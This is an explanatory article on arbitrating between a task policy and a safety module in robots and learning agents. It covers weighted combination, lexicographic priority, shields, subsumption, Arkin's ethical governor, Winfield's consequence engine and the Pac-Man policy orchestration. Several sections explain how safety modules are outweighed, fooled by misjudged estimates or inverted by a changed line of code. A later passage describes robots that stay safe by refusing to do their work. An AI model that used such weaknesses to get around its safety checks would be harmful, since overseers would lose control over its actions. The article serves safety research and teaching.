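# Combining a task policy with a separate safety policy, and where the combination fails

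## What it means to combine a task policy with a safety policy

Many robots and learning agents choose their actions using two parts, a task policy and a safety module. The task policy selects actions to achieve the assigned goal, such as delivering a parcel or winning a game. The safety module keeps the behaviour safe or ethical, and may be a second policy, a filter, a classifier or a set of written rules. The machine can execute only one action at a time, so the designer also needs an arbitration rule to turn the two outputs into one action.

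Most designs combine the two policies using one of four kinds of rule. Weighted combination adds the two policies' scores. Lexicographic priority satisfies safety first, then chooses among the remaining options based on the task. A shield removes or replaces unsafe actions. Subsumption stacks controllers in layers, and one layer can suppress another's signals. These rules fail in different places. A very capable task policy can outweigh one safety module and get past another because of that module's errors. Even when both policies work as designed, their combination can produce a robot that hurts someone or never moves.

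### States, actions, rewards and values

Most of these systems come from reinforcement learning or borrow its vocabulary. In the textbook chapter *Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define reinforcement learning as learning "how to map situations to actions" to maximise a numerical reward. The learner tries actions to find out which ones bring the most reward, without being told which are right. The reward sometimes comes long after the action.

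A delivery robot rolls down a corridor and meets a person coming the other way. The state is the information the robot has about its situation, such as its position, speed, battery charge and distance to the person. The actions are the choices open to it, which here are to continue at full speed, pass slowly or stop. After each action, the robot enters a new state and receives a reward, a single number that is high when the delivery goes well. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

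The learner tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) illustrates why the sum matters with a drone that serves as a flying base station for phones. If the drone hovers over a dense crowd with a low battery, it collects high rewards for a while and then fails its mission. If it leaves to recharge, it collects less now but may collect more overall. The value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ captures this by giving the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The value of an action therefore depends on which policy the agent follows afterwards, which causes problems when two policies control the same robot.

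On the safety side, a safety critic plays the same part as $Q$. It is a learned estimate of the risk that follows from taking an action in a state. For the robot in the corridor, suppose the two parts supply these numbers:

| Action | Task value $Q$ | Probability of harm $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | 0.30 |
| Pass slowly | 7 | 0.02 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

### Why engineers keep safety apart from the task

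Instead of using a separate safety module, a designer could write safety into the reward by subtracting points for every collision. Bista's reward for the drones combines a term for service quality with weighted penalties for energy use, collisions and rule violations. Bista warns that the learned policy may break the constraints if the penalties are too weak. In the experiments in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), which used penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for safety violations, higher penalties made the agents safer but did not guarantee safety.

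One reason to separate the two policies is that the safety policy can be reused. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, point out that a policy good at both the task and safety is hard to find, and that repeating the search for each new task is cumbersome. A module that keeps a robot from hitting people can be used for both parcel delivery and floor cleaning. Such a module is also easier to build than a policy that must do both jobs. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) likens the learning algorithm to a student driver whom someone else can overrule. That person must keep the car safe but doesn't have to drive it well. More recently, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, present a filter meant to work with arbitrary controllers and test it on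 collision avoidance with one vehicle and with several.

Verification is another reason to keep the two policies separate, and probably the more important one in aviation and spaceflight. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), methods for verifying a new kind of controller have historically arrived years to decades after the controller. A separate safety mechanism lets engineers use the new controller before those methods are available. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) uses the split to isolate the unverified components, so that confidence in the whole system rests on the filter.

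The split also lets different people take responsibility for each policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car whose fixed rules (keep to the lane, stop at red lights, obey the speed limit) go into a formal specification, while the learning algorithm handles the passenger's destination and preference for smooth driving. A safety team can be responsible for the specification, and another team can retrain the driving policy without revising it.

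*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for a single joint policy, because a filter that activates only near danger makes jerky, erratic corrections when a task policy with no notion of safety keeps pushing toward that danger. Work that keeps two policies partly supports this argument. In *RECREG* (2026), the task policy may get stuck proposing high-reward but unsafe actions unless its training includes a corrective mechanism. *FAITH* (2026) puts no safety term in the task reward but trains the task policy through the filter, so that it can adapt to the interventions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest defence of separation among these papers. It proves that a policy trained behind a perfect filter can match, in the long run, the best policy that is safe at all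 times. A perfect filter blocks an action only when the action would leave the safe set, so the result depends on knowing that set exactly, and it isn't known exactly for most robots.

### Combining rewards, combining policies, filtering actions

Designers can join task and safety at three points, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Designers can combine the rewards by training a single learner on a weighted sum, $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$, which leaves no separate safety module when the robot runs. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that the value function of the summed reward equals the weighted sum of the component value functions, $Q^{\pi} = \sum_i w_i Q_i^{\pi}$, provided that every component refers to the same policy $\pi$.

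They can also train the parts separately and combine the finished policies by adding up their scores. The proviso then fails, because each part has learned its values on the assumption that it will control every later step. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls such estimates "selfish". If the corridor robot's safety critic learned alongside a cautious policy of its own, it might put the harm of "continue" at 0.05, because that policy would brake one step later. But the task policy is in control at that step and does not brake, so the true figure is 0.30. Each part's estimates are correct for the policy it was trained with, but their sum is wrong for the combined policy. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) describes a known remedy, which is to train each component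 on the behaviour of the arbiter, the combined policy that chooses the actions.

Another way to combine the policies is to filter actions. The task policy selects an action, and the safety module either allows it or replaces it with another. The module doesn't need to share a scale with the task, so it can work without the point value of a delivery. An override occurs when the executed action differs from the one the task policy selected.

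### The four rules in the corridor

Under weighted combination the robot takes the action with the highest value of

$$(1-w)\,Q(a) - w \cdot 100 \cdot h(a),$$

where 100 is the price, in task points, that the designer puts on a harm. With $w = 0.2$, continuing scores $8 - 6 = 2$, passing slowly scores $5.6 - 0.4 = 5.2$ and stopping scores 0, so the robot passes slowly. The result isn't delicate. Any weight between about 0.10 and 0.78 gives the same choice.

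Lexicographic priority ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines it as comparing two lists of numbers from the front and letting the first entry that differs settle the order. With safety first, action $a$ beats action $b$ if $h(a) < h(b)$, or if $h(a) = h(b)$ and $Q(a) > Q(b)$. Under this rule the robot stops, giving up 7 points of task value to remove a 2 per cent risk. Under the paper's "Safety First" axiom, an option with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe option. No single reward number can express this preference, because with any finite penalty for the unsafe outcome, a small enough risk becomes worth taking. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) provides learning algorithms for such priorities and applies them to safety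 constraints.

Strict priority is often too strict, so designers add an allowance. The robot keeps every action whose harm is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest available, and picks the one with the highest task value from those:

$$\max_a Q(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(a) \le \min_{a'} h(a') + \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, "continue" is forbidden and the robot passes slowly. Rietz and colleagues use an allowance of this form and show that it can also be written as a sum in which each forbidden action has a score of minus infinity, which no task value can offset.

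A risk allowance applies to each decision separately, so the total risk grows with the number of decisions. If a slow pass carries a true risk of 0.02 and the encounters are independent, fifty passes carry a 64 per cent chance of at least one harm, even if every pass complies with the rule. Hsu and colleagues would accept a small probability of failure in a robot vacuum cleaner but are wary of it where the stakes are high, as in autonomous driving.

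A shield works on a set $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ of permitted actions. In the notation of Oh and colleagues, it is a function $\phi$ with

$$\phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ if } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s), \quad \text{otherwise some } a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

With a limit of 0.05 on harm, the shield blocks "continue". What the robot does instead depends on whether the shield sits before or after the learner, two positions that Alshiekh and colleagues describe. If the shield sits before the learner, it gives the task policy a list of safe actions, and the policy picks "pass slowly". If it sits after the learner, it receives "continue" and must substitute another action, for which a cautious designer may well have chosen "stop".

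A shield in the strict sense is built from a model of the environment, which is also the source of its formal guarantees, and it accounts for what can happen later. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The safe set is therefore defined as the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Hsu and colleagues note that a drone flying at a wall too fast to turn away is already outside this set, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

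For continuous commands such as speed or steering, the usual way to combine the two policies is a safety filter, which changes the command as little as safety requires. It would reduce the delivery robot's speed to the highest permitted value. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides such filters into two parts, a monitor that evaluates each command and a mechanism that replaces unsafe ones.

A shield and a priority rule with an allowance appear equivalent in the corridor, but they differ when every option exceeds the shield's risk limit. Suppose the person stumbles towards the robot and even stopping carries a risk of 0.10. The priority rule still permits any action with a risk of up to 0.15, because it adds its allowance to the lowest risk available. A shield with a fixed limit of 0.05 blocks every action, so it needs a fallback, such as a recovery policy that steers back to safe states.

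Subsumption sends the upper layer's command to the motors if that layer is active, and the lower layer's command otherwise, without comparing scores. For example, a delivery robot might have a person-avoidance layer set to stop it whenever someone comes within two metres. When someone does, the robot stops if that layer is on top and continues if the delivery layer is on top instead.

### When two numbers change

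If "continue" is worth 100 instead of 10, perhaps because the parcel is blood for an operating theatre, its weighted score becomes $80 - 6 = 74$, against 5.2 for passing slowly. The robot then drives on at full speed with a 30 per cent chance of harm. At $w = 0.2$, any task value above 14 is enough to cause this. Raising the weight is a poor defence, because the robot passes slowly under the new values only if $w$ is between 0.769 and 0.778. It continues if $w$ is lower and stops if $w$ is higher. Rietz and colleagues make the general point that, when rewards are summed, a low-priority subtask with a large enough reward scale can override a high-priority one. The other rules all make the same choice as before, since none of them lets a higher task value justify risk beyond the limit.

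If the task value is 10 again but the module estimates the harm of "continue" as 0.01 when it is really 0.30, the weighted score for continuing is 7.8, the highest of the three. The priority rule with the allowance permits continuing and selects it, and the shield does not block it. Strict priority still stops the robot, because 0.01 is more than 0. If the estimate were 0, "continue" would tie with "stop" on harm, and the robot would continue because that action has the higher task value.

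| Arbitration | Original numbers | "Continue" worth 100 | Harm misjudged as 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, $w = 0.2$ | Pass slowly | Continue | Continue |
| Strict priority | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Priority, allowance 0.05 | Pass slowly | Pass slowly | Continue |
| Shield, limit 0.05 | Blocks "continue" | Blocks "continue" | Continue |
| Subsumption, safety on top | Stop | Stop | Stop, unless the trigger uses the estimate |
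| Subsumption, task on top | Continue | Continue | Continue |

A misjudgement like this can result from optimisation as well as from chance. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that act on learned predictions, observes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the robot has a hundred ways of passing the person instead of three, with some error in each harm estimate. The task policy takes the most rewarding option whose estimated harm is within the limit. If faster options are both more rewarding and more dangerous, the fast ones that fall within the limit will mostly be those whose harm the module has underestimated. A better task policy searches more widely and finds more of these options.

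### Circumvention, and robots that are safe but useless

Both changes to the corridor end in circumvention, meaning that the task policy's choices bring about a harm the module was there to prevent. The module can be outweighed, as at a task value of 100; it can be wrong, as with the estimate of 0.01; or it can fail to trigger, as when a person steps out from behind a door and the two-metre sensor detects them too late. The term does not imply intent. The delivery policy has no representation of the safety module and no plan to defeat it, but it can circumvent the module just by maximising task value.

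The opposite failure is a robot that harms nobody but does no work. Under strict priority, the delivery robot halts whenever a person is in the corridor, so in a busy hospital it may never arrive. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot can avoid collisions forever by never moving, and they describe prototype driverless cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on robot learning, scores task progress and safety cost separately because a movement can advance the task while making unsafe contact, or avoid all contact and leave the task undone. A count of collisions alone would give a perfect score to a robot that never moved. A count of overrides is also hard to interpret, because it can be high when the safety module is preventing accidents or when the task policy is stuck because the module keeps blocking it.

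The two failures call for opposite corrections, and a designer can get both wrong at once. Suppose that, after an accident involving the misjudged estimate, the designer tightens the shield's limit from 0.05 to 0.01. The shield now forbids passing slowly, whose risk is correctly estimated at 0.02, but still allows continuing at full speed, whose risk is wrongly estimated at 0.01.

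## Layered robots: subsumption and the ethical layer

Under subsumption, the corridor robot stopped for a person or drove on depending on which layer was on top. The design that gave subsumption its name puts obstacle avoidance in the bottom layer. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, describes a robot about 17 inches across, with a ring of twelve sonar sensors, that wandered around a laboratory and a machine room at MIT. Most mobile robots of the time ran a chain of stages, from sensing through mapping and planning to motor control, and could do nothing until every stage was in place. Brooks instead built one complete behaviour, debugged it, left it unaltered and added the next one on top.

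### Avoid, wander, explore

The bottom layer, level 0, keeps the robot from touching anything. It treats every object the sonars detect as a repelling force, and when the sum of these forces becomes significant, a module named Runaway commands the robot to turn away. A second module, Collide, sends a halt signal when something is directly ahead.

Level 1 makes the robot wander. It picks a new random heading about every ten seconds, and a module named Avoid combines this heading with the repelling force, so the robot goes roughly that way but steers around obstacles. Level 2 makes the robot explore by looking for a corridor of free space, planning a path along it and sending Avoid headings that replace the random ones.

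The modules are small programs that send each other messages along wires. A higher layer takes control by running an extra wire into a lower one. If the wire ends at a module's output, it inhibits that output, and whatever the module sends during a set time is lost. If it ends at a module's input, it suppresses the usual input and supplies a replacement. Either way, the lower layer keeps computing and gets no signal that its messages have been blocked.

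Level 1 suppresses one of the robot's two safety responses. Avoid's command replaces Runaway's at the input to the module that turns the robot, with a time constant of 20.0 in Brooks's code. The robot still doesn't hit things, because Avoid uses the same repelling force as Runaway, so its command already takes obstacles into account. Collide can also still stop the robot, because no wire from a higher level connects to the halt line.

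Brooks chose both of these when he wired the robot, and the suppression rule doesn't require either. Suppose an engineer adds a delivery layer that sends its headings straight to the turning module, bypassing Avoid. The layer would still suppress Runaway, but its commands would ignore obstacles. Collide would still halt the robot in front of a wall, but it only reacts to objects dead ahead, and halting doesn't get the robot out of the way of a trolley coming from the side. If the engineer then inhibited the halt signal because the robot kept stopping in doorways, the robot would have no protection left, even though level 0 would be running exactly as Brooks built it.

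The time limit on suppression gives some protection. If a higher layer crashes or is too slow, its messages stop, the suppression expires and level 0 controls the motors again. This doesn't help if a task layer keeps sending bad commands.

Brooks reports that the robot ran for several hours without a collision, though the people acting as moving obstacles took care to move slowly. Sometimes the layers brought it to a standstill. If a sonar error led level 2 to choose a goal behind a wall, the robot drove towards the wall until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled. Avoid ignores very small motions, so it issued no command. A level 2 module that detects idleness then started a search for a new corridor, which got the robot moving again.

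### A veto placed last

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech developed an ethical governor for armed robots. It sits at the other end of the chain, between the controller that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. Every proposal to use lethal force has to pass through it, and no later task layer can suppress its output.

The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and checks them against two sets of rules. The first set contains prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and violating any one of them blocks the attack. The second contains obligations, at least one of which must require the attack. If the proposal passes both checks, the governor searches for the combination of weapon and release point that would do the least collateral damage. It still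 blocks the attack if that damage would be too high relative to the target's military importance.

In one simulated test, a drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted zone. The designers had set the task controller to attack every identified enemy, so it proposed to fire, and the governor blocked it because of the cemetery. In another test, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The prohibitions therefore have strict priority, and among the actions they allow, the governor weighs civilian harm against military value, using a table whose entries the designers made up for the demonstration.

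As with the shield in the corridor, a more valuable target can't outweigh a prohibition, but an error in the logical statements can still allow an attack that should be prohibited. If the perception system fails to register the cemetery, for example, no prohibition matches. Arkin's design assumes that a robot can distinguish combatants from civilians and estimate how certain it is.

### Simulating the consequences

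A module that only blocks actions can keep a robot from pushing someone into a hole, but it can't make the robot stop someone who is walking into one. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues therefore argue that the ethical part of a robot should generate actions as well as block them.

Alan Winfield, one of the paper's co-authors, had already built a robot that steps in. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, fitted a small wheeled robot with what they call a consequence engine. This is a simulator that runs alongside the normal controller and predicts what each possible action would do to the robot and to anyone nearby. In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four possible actions. The engine simulates each of them and gives each outcome a danger score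 from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

The robot then selects an action by a short rule. If every action is equally safe for the person, it takes one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest danger to the person, which here is "ahead right". In the terms used for the corridor, this is lexicographic priority with the person first and the robot second, with no allowance for small differences. If two actions had danger scores of 4.0 and 3.9 for the person, the robot would take the second even if that sent it into the hole.

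On Robohub, a robotics news site, Winfield described the engine as a governor that rules out actions and leaves the rest to the controller. In the example with the hole, this distinction makes little difference, because the engine rules out three of the four actions and so effectively chooses the fourth.

The experiments used small research robots called e-pucks, with a second e-puck standing in for the person. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm on each side, that only the first robot could detect. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so every half-second the engine could simulate about 300 seconds of movement, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for each of 30 actions. The team could no longer score so many actions by hand, so it computed each score as the sum of two terms. One term drew the robot towards its goal. The other, which was stronger, drew it towards anyone in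 danger and was zero when nobody was. The safety logic then took account of the estimated danger to each robot. In practice, the design mixed a priority rule with a weighted combination.

When the robot was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When one stand-in robot was heading for the hole, the first robot left its route every time and drove into the stand-in's path. This triggered the stand-in's collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole. The first robot then continued to its own goal.

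### Two people in danger

The third trial added a second stand-in, and both headed for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the robot rescued only one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to Winfield's (2014) blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot*, which has the same title as the paper. The robot therefore saved neither in 42 per cent of the runs, although there was clearly time to save one.

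The videos of the failed runs showed that the robot started towards one stand-in, detected the danger to the other, turned towards that one and so lost the time it needed to reach either. Winfield calls this dithering. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) attributes it to the engine's schedule, since a robot that re-evaluates its options every half-second can also change its decision that often.

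The same schedule made the single rescues reliable. The engine keeps no memory from one cycle to the next, which Winfield and colleagues credit with correcting simulation errors as the robot gets closer. But this also means the engine can abandon a rescue it has begun. In the dilemma, the simulator and the selection rule both worked as designed, and each choice was reasonable given the scores at that moment, but the sequence of choices led to failure. Even the successes depended on luck, because small differences in starting position and timing sometimes made one danger show up before the other.

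Winfield and colleagues considered a rule for choosing which of the two people to save, but decided against it because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should settle such a rule. This seems right about that choice, but less so about whether to finish a rescue. The robot could toss a coin and commit to the result, which would rank neither person above the other and would probably have saved someone in many of the 14 failed runs.

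### The ethical layer on humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the design to the NAO, a humanoid robot about 60 cm tall. They take from Arkin the idea of a separate layer that evaluates behaviour before the robot executes it, and call theirs the Ethical Layer. It goes through a cycle about once a second:

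1. The controller infers where the other robot, again a stand-in for a person, is going. It lists up to five candidate actions, which are to walk to either of two marked places or to one of three points on the other robot's path. It drops any point it couldn't reach first.
2. The layer simulates each candidate. It assumes that both robots walk in straight lines and stop if they come within half a metre of each other.
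3. The layer scores the predicted outcomes.
4. The layer overrides the controller if the best candidate beats the next best by at least 0.2.

The safety score depends on the distance $d$, in metres, between the place where a robot is predicted to end up and the dangerous place:

$$I = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at half a metre. If the person's score is above 0.75, meaning they are predicted to end up more than about 36 cm from the danger, the layer ranks the action by the robot's own safety and by whether the action obeys orders. At 0.75 or below, the layer ranks the action only by the person's safety.

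Vanderelst and Winfield tested the layer against Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. They ran four experiments and plotted five trials of each. When the robot's initial goal was the dangerous place, it went to the safe one instead. When the stand-in ordered it to the dangerous place, it obeyed. When the stand-in walked towards danger, the robot intercepted it, coming closer to the danger than the stand-in did. When the robot also had orders to go elsewhere, it made the rescue before carrying them out. The rescues were easier because the robot could walk at about 8 cm per second and the stand-in at only 3.

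The margin of 0.2 is there to prevent needless switching between actions with close scores, but it would create a different problem in the dilemma with two people. If both are in equal danger, the two rescues score about the same. Neither beats the other by 0.2, so the layer doesn't override anything and the robot would carry on with its errand.

Another weak point is the list of candidate actions, because the layer can only choose from the options it receives. In the 2017 design the task controller produces that list, so if it never includes the rescue, the robot won't attempt one, even if the layer makes no mistake. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, an earlier version of the work, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) proposed giving the layer its own generator of candidates. Their example is a factory robot that always considers stopping a person who approaches dangerous equipment, whatever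 its current task.

### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used the same kind of layer to show how easily someone could turn it against the person it protects. Their experiment imitated a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. Two places on the floor served as buttons, one of them correct. One NAO robot played a human who didn't know which button was correct, and the other played an assistant that did.

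The assistant could do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point at the left or right button. About once a second, its ethical layer predicted where both robots would end up after each action, assuming that the human goes wherever the assistant points. It computed a score for the human, $q_h$, and one for the assistant, $q_e$, using the formula above with $d$ as the distance from the incorrect button. A last line of code combined the two into a value $q$, and the layer enforced the action with the highest $q$ if the highest and lowest values differed by more than 0.2.

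Changing that last line gave three different robots. Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs of each robot for each of the human's two starting choices:

| Last line | Robot | Human starts towards the correct button | Human starts towards the incorrect button |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q = q_h$ | Ethical | Does nothing | Points to the correct button, and the human switches |
| $q = q_e$ | Competitive | Walks to the correct button and blocks the human | Walks to the correct button and leaves the human to lose |
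| $q = -q_h$ | Aggressive | Points to the incorrect button, and the human switches | Does nothing |

The threshold of 0.2 can do little to restrain the layer here. Pointing to the incorrect button is always among the five options and gives the human a score near 0.08, while pointing to the correct one gives a score near 1. The gap between the best and worst scores is therefore wide in almost every cycle, for both the aggressive and the ethical robot. The 2017 rule, which compared the best action with the next best, was much harder to satisfy.

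Whether this experiment is relevant to circumvention depends on who makes the change. Here a programmer rewrote the safety module, much as an operator might switch off a safety system in a car. No task policy defeated the module. The assistant started each trial with no task and stood still until its layer gave it something to do. The arbitration rule worked equally well in all three versions and enforced whatever the last line ranked highest.

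The experiment does show the danger of giving a safety module the power to act. If someone inverted a module that could only veto proposals, it would block good ones and pass bad ones. That would be serious in an armed drone whose controller proposes to attack every enemy, but the module could only pass harms that the task controller had already proposed. The inverted Ethical Layer generated a new way to hurt the human, using its model of the human's behaviour. The power to start a rescue, which Bremner and colleagues want such modules to have, also makes a corrupted module more dangerous.

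Vanderelst and Winfield argue that an attacker would find it far harder to turn a robot without explicit ethics into a weapon, because an ethical robot concentrates its behaviour in a few rules. This is their reply to the objection that a single changed line can ruin almost any program, and that reversing the sign in a car's steering code would be worse. Their argument is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. They would have needed to compare the ethical robot with one that had no ethical layer and measure how much work it takes to make each harmful.

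### Who may change the rules

Bremner and colleagues offer a partial defence against altered rules. They write the layer's ethical rules as explicit logic and use a model checker, a program that goes through every possible run of a system, to prove that the decisions follow Asimov's laws. This check should catch an inverted rule before the robot leaves the workshop, but not one that a hacker installs afterwards. They also add a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. The proof only covers what the layer decides given its beliefs about the world, so Bremner and colleagues say they can show that the robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing. For example, a robot that is wrong about the position of the hole could pass the check and still fail to save anyone.

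Vanderelst and Winfield name three ways someone might corrupt an ethical robot. A manufacturer could build in subtle unethical behaviour for profit, and they cite Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions as an example. A user or support engineer could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. A hacker could change the rules across a whole fleet of driverless cars, which they consider the most serious risk. To guard against bad settings, they recommend that robots have no adjustable ethics settings. When they proposed the layer two years earlier, they had considered it an advantage that different users could have different settings. Arkin's governor falls between these two positions. Changing the rules that encode the laws of war requires two keys, but each constraint also has a flag that lets an operator override it.

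To protect the ethical rules from hacking, Vanderelst and Winfield suggest encrypting them or having the robot confirm them with a secure server, but they doubt that either would stop a determined attacker. In the 2016 version of their paper, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, a failed server check disables the robot. In the 2018 version, it disables only the ethical layer and the robot keeps running, so an attacker could disable that layer by making the check fail.

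Their conclusion also changed between the two versions. In 2016 they still advocated ethical robots, provided that governance backed by legislation prevented misuse. By 2018 they seriously doubted that ethical decision-making should be built into safety-critical robots, because someone might compromise the rules even under strong governance. Winfield wrote in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but he was no longer sure.

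In his 2025 account, whose title still expresses that doubt, he reports that no ethical robots were in use in the real world and that none were likely for some years. In March 2026, he discussed new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics on Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026). These standards apply to the people who build robots.

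## Weighing ethics against reward in Pac-Man and text games

A designer can combine the outputs of the task and safety policies using weights, so that both influence every action, instead of letting one policy replace the other's action. Roboticists were already combining movement commands this way in the 1980s.

### Averaging movement commands

In *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, Arkin (1989) describes a robot he worked on well before the ethical governor. Each of its behaviours, such as staying on the sidewalk or avoiding an obstacle, produces a velocity vector (a direction and a speed). The robot adds the vectors and moves along the sum.

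Averaging two good commands can produce a bad one. Suppose a post stands straight ahead of a robot. One behaviour steers 30 degrees left to pass it, and another steers 30 degrees right. Either command would be safe on its own, but their average is zero degrees, so the robot drives into the post.

Vectors can also cancel out, as they did when Brooks's robot stalled in front of a wall. In Arkin's example, an obstacle blocks the whole sidewalk and the robot stops. His remedy was to let the behaviours communicate. When the robot stops, the sidewalk behaviour weakens its pull until the robot has gone around the obstacle on the grass, and then restores it to full strength. In a hallway the same remedy would send the robot into the wall, so there the pull never weakens, and the robot stops and requests a new route. The right weight therefore depends on where the robot is, and the designer has to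 know this in advance.

Rosenblatt (1997), in *DAMN*, a paper on an architecture for mobile robots, has the behaviours vote, so that nothing needs to average their commands. Each behaviour gives every possible steering command a score from −1 to +1. An arbiter multiplies the scores by a weight for each behaviour, adds them up and picks the command with the highest total. With equal weights, the votes on the post might look like this:

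| Steering command | Behaviour that prefers left | Behaviour that prefers right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees left | +1.0 | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| Straight ahead | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 30 degrees right | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |

The robot turns right and misses the post. But the task can still outweigh safety in the vote. Suppose a goal-seeking behaviour has a weight of 0.8 and votes +1 for straight ahead and 0 for the turns. Obstacle avoidance has a weight of 0.2 and votes −1 for straight ahead and +1 for the turns. Straight ahead then gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and each turn gets 0.2, so the robot hits the post. The cap on votes helps a little, since a more valuable destination can't push a vote above +1. To choose the robot's speed, the architecture used a stricter rule, in which each behaviour set a maximum and the arbiter took the lowest.

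### Learning not to eat ghosts

A system can also keep two complete policies and choose which one acts at each step. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) did this for Pac-Man in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*.

In their version of the game, Pac-Man earns 10 points for each dot, 500 for clearing the maze and 200 for eating a ghost. It loses 500 points if a ghost catches it and 1 point for every step. Pac-Man can eat ghosts only while they are "scared", which lasts for 40 frames after it swallows one of two capsules. The team chose "do not eat ghosts" as the rule of conduct. The agent is not given this rule and must infer it from examples of good behaviour.

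The team generated the examples with a program, although human examples would have been ideal. They trained a policy with an extra penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten, replaced 3 per cent of its moves with random ones to imitate human error, and recorded 100 demonstrations.

The next step was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. The method assumes that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of a few features, here dots eaten, ghosts eaten, winning and losing. For a candidate set of weights, the algorithm finds the best policy, measures how often each feature occurs under that policy, and compares these frequencies with those in the demonstrations. It uses the differences to find weights that fit better.

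Demonstrations reveal only the relative sizes of the weights, so the team rescaled them to about the same total size as the game's own rewards. Ignoring signs, those add up to 1,210. On that scale, the learned weights are roughly:

| Event | Points in the game | Learned from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +3 |
| Winning | +500 | +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −225 |

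The team then trained a constrained policy on the learned rewards. Over 100 games, it averaged 1268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. A reward policy, trained on the ordinary points, averaged 1675.86. The difference of about 407 points is roughly the value of two ghosts. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most 1370, so the constrained policy lost few points other than those for eating ghosts.

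### Choosing a policy at every step

The team combined the two policies using a contextual bandit, a learning algorithm that repeatedly chooses among a few options based on information about the situation. Here, it chose between the two policies based on the distance to the nearest scared ghost and a constant.

For each policy, the bandit keeps an estimate of the reward that follows from choosing it, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. At each step, it draws a plausible value for each policy and plays the one with the higher draw. It then updates its estimate using the reward

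$$r = \lambda\,\bigl(r^C + \gamma V^C(s')\bigr) + (1-\lambda)\,\bigl(r^R + \gamma V^R(s')\bigr).$$

Here $r^C$ is the learned reward for the step and $r^R$ is the game's own reward. $V^C(s')$ and $V^R(s')$ are the values of the next state under the constrained policy and the reward policy, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The designer sets the weight $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 0 the bandit always plays the reward policy, and when it is 1 the bandit always plays the constrained policy.

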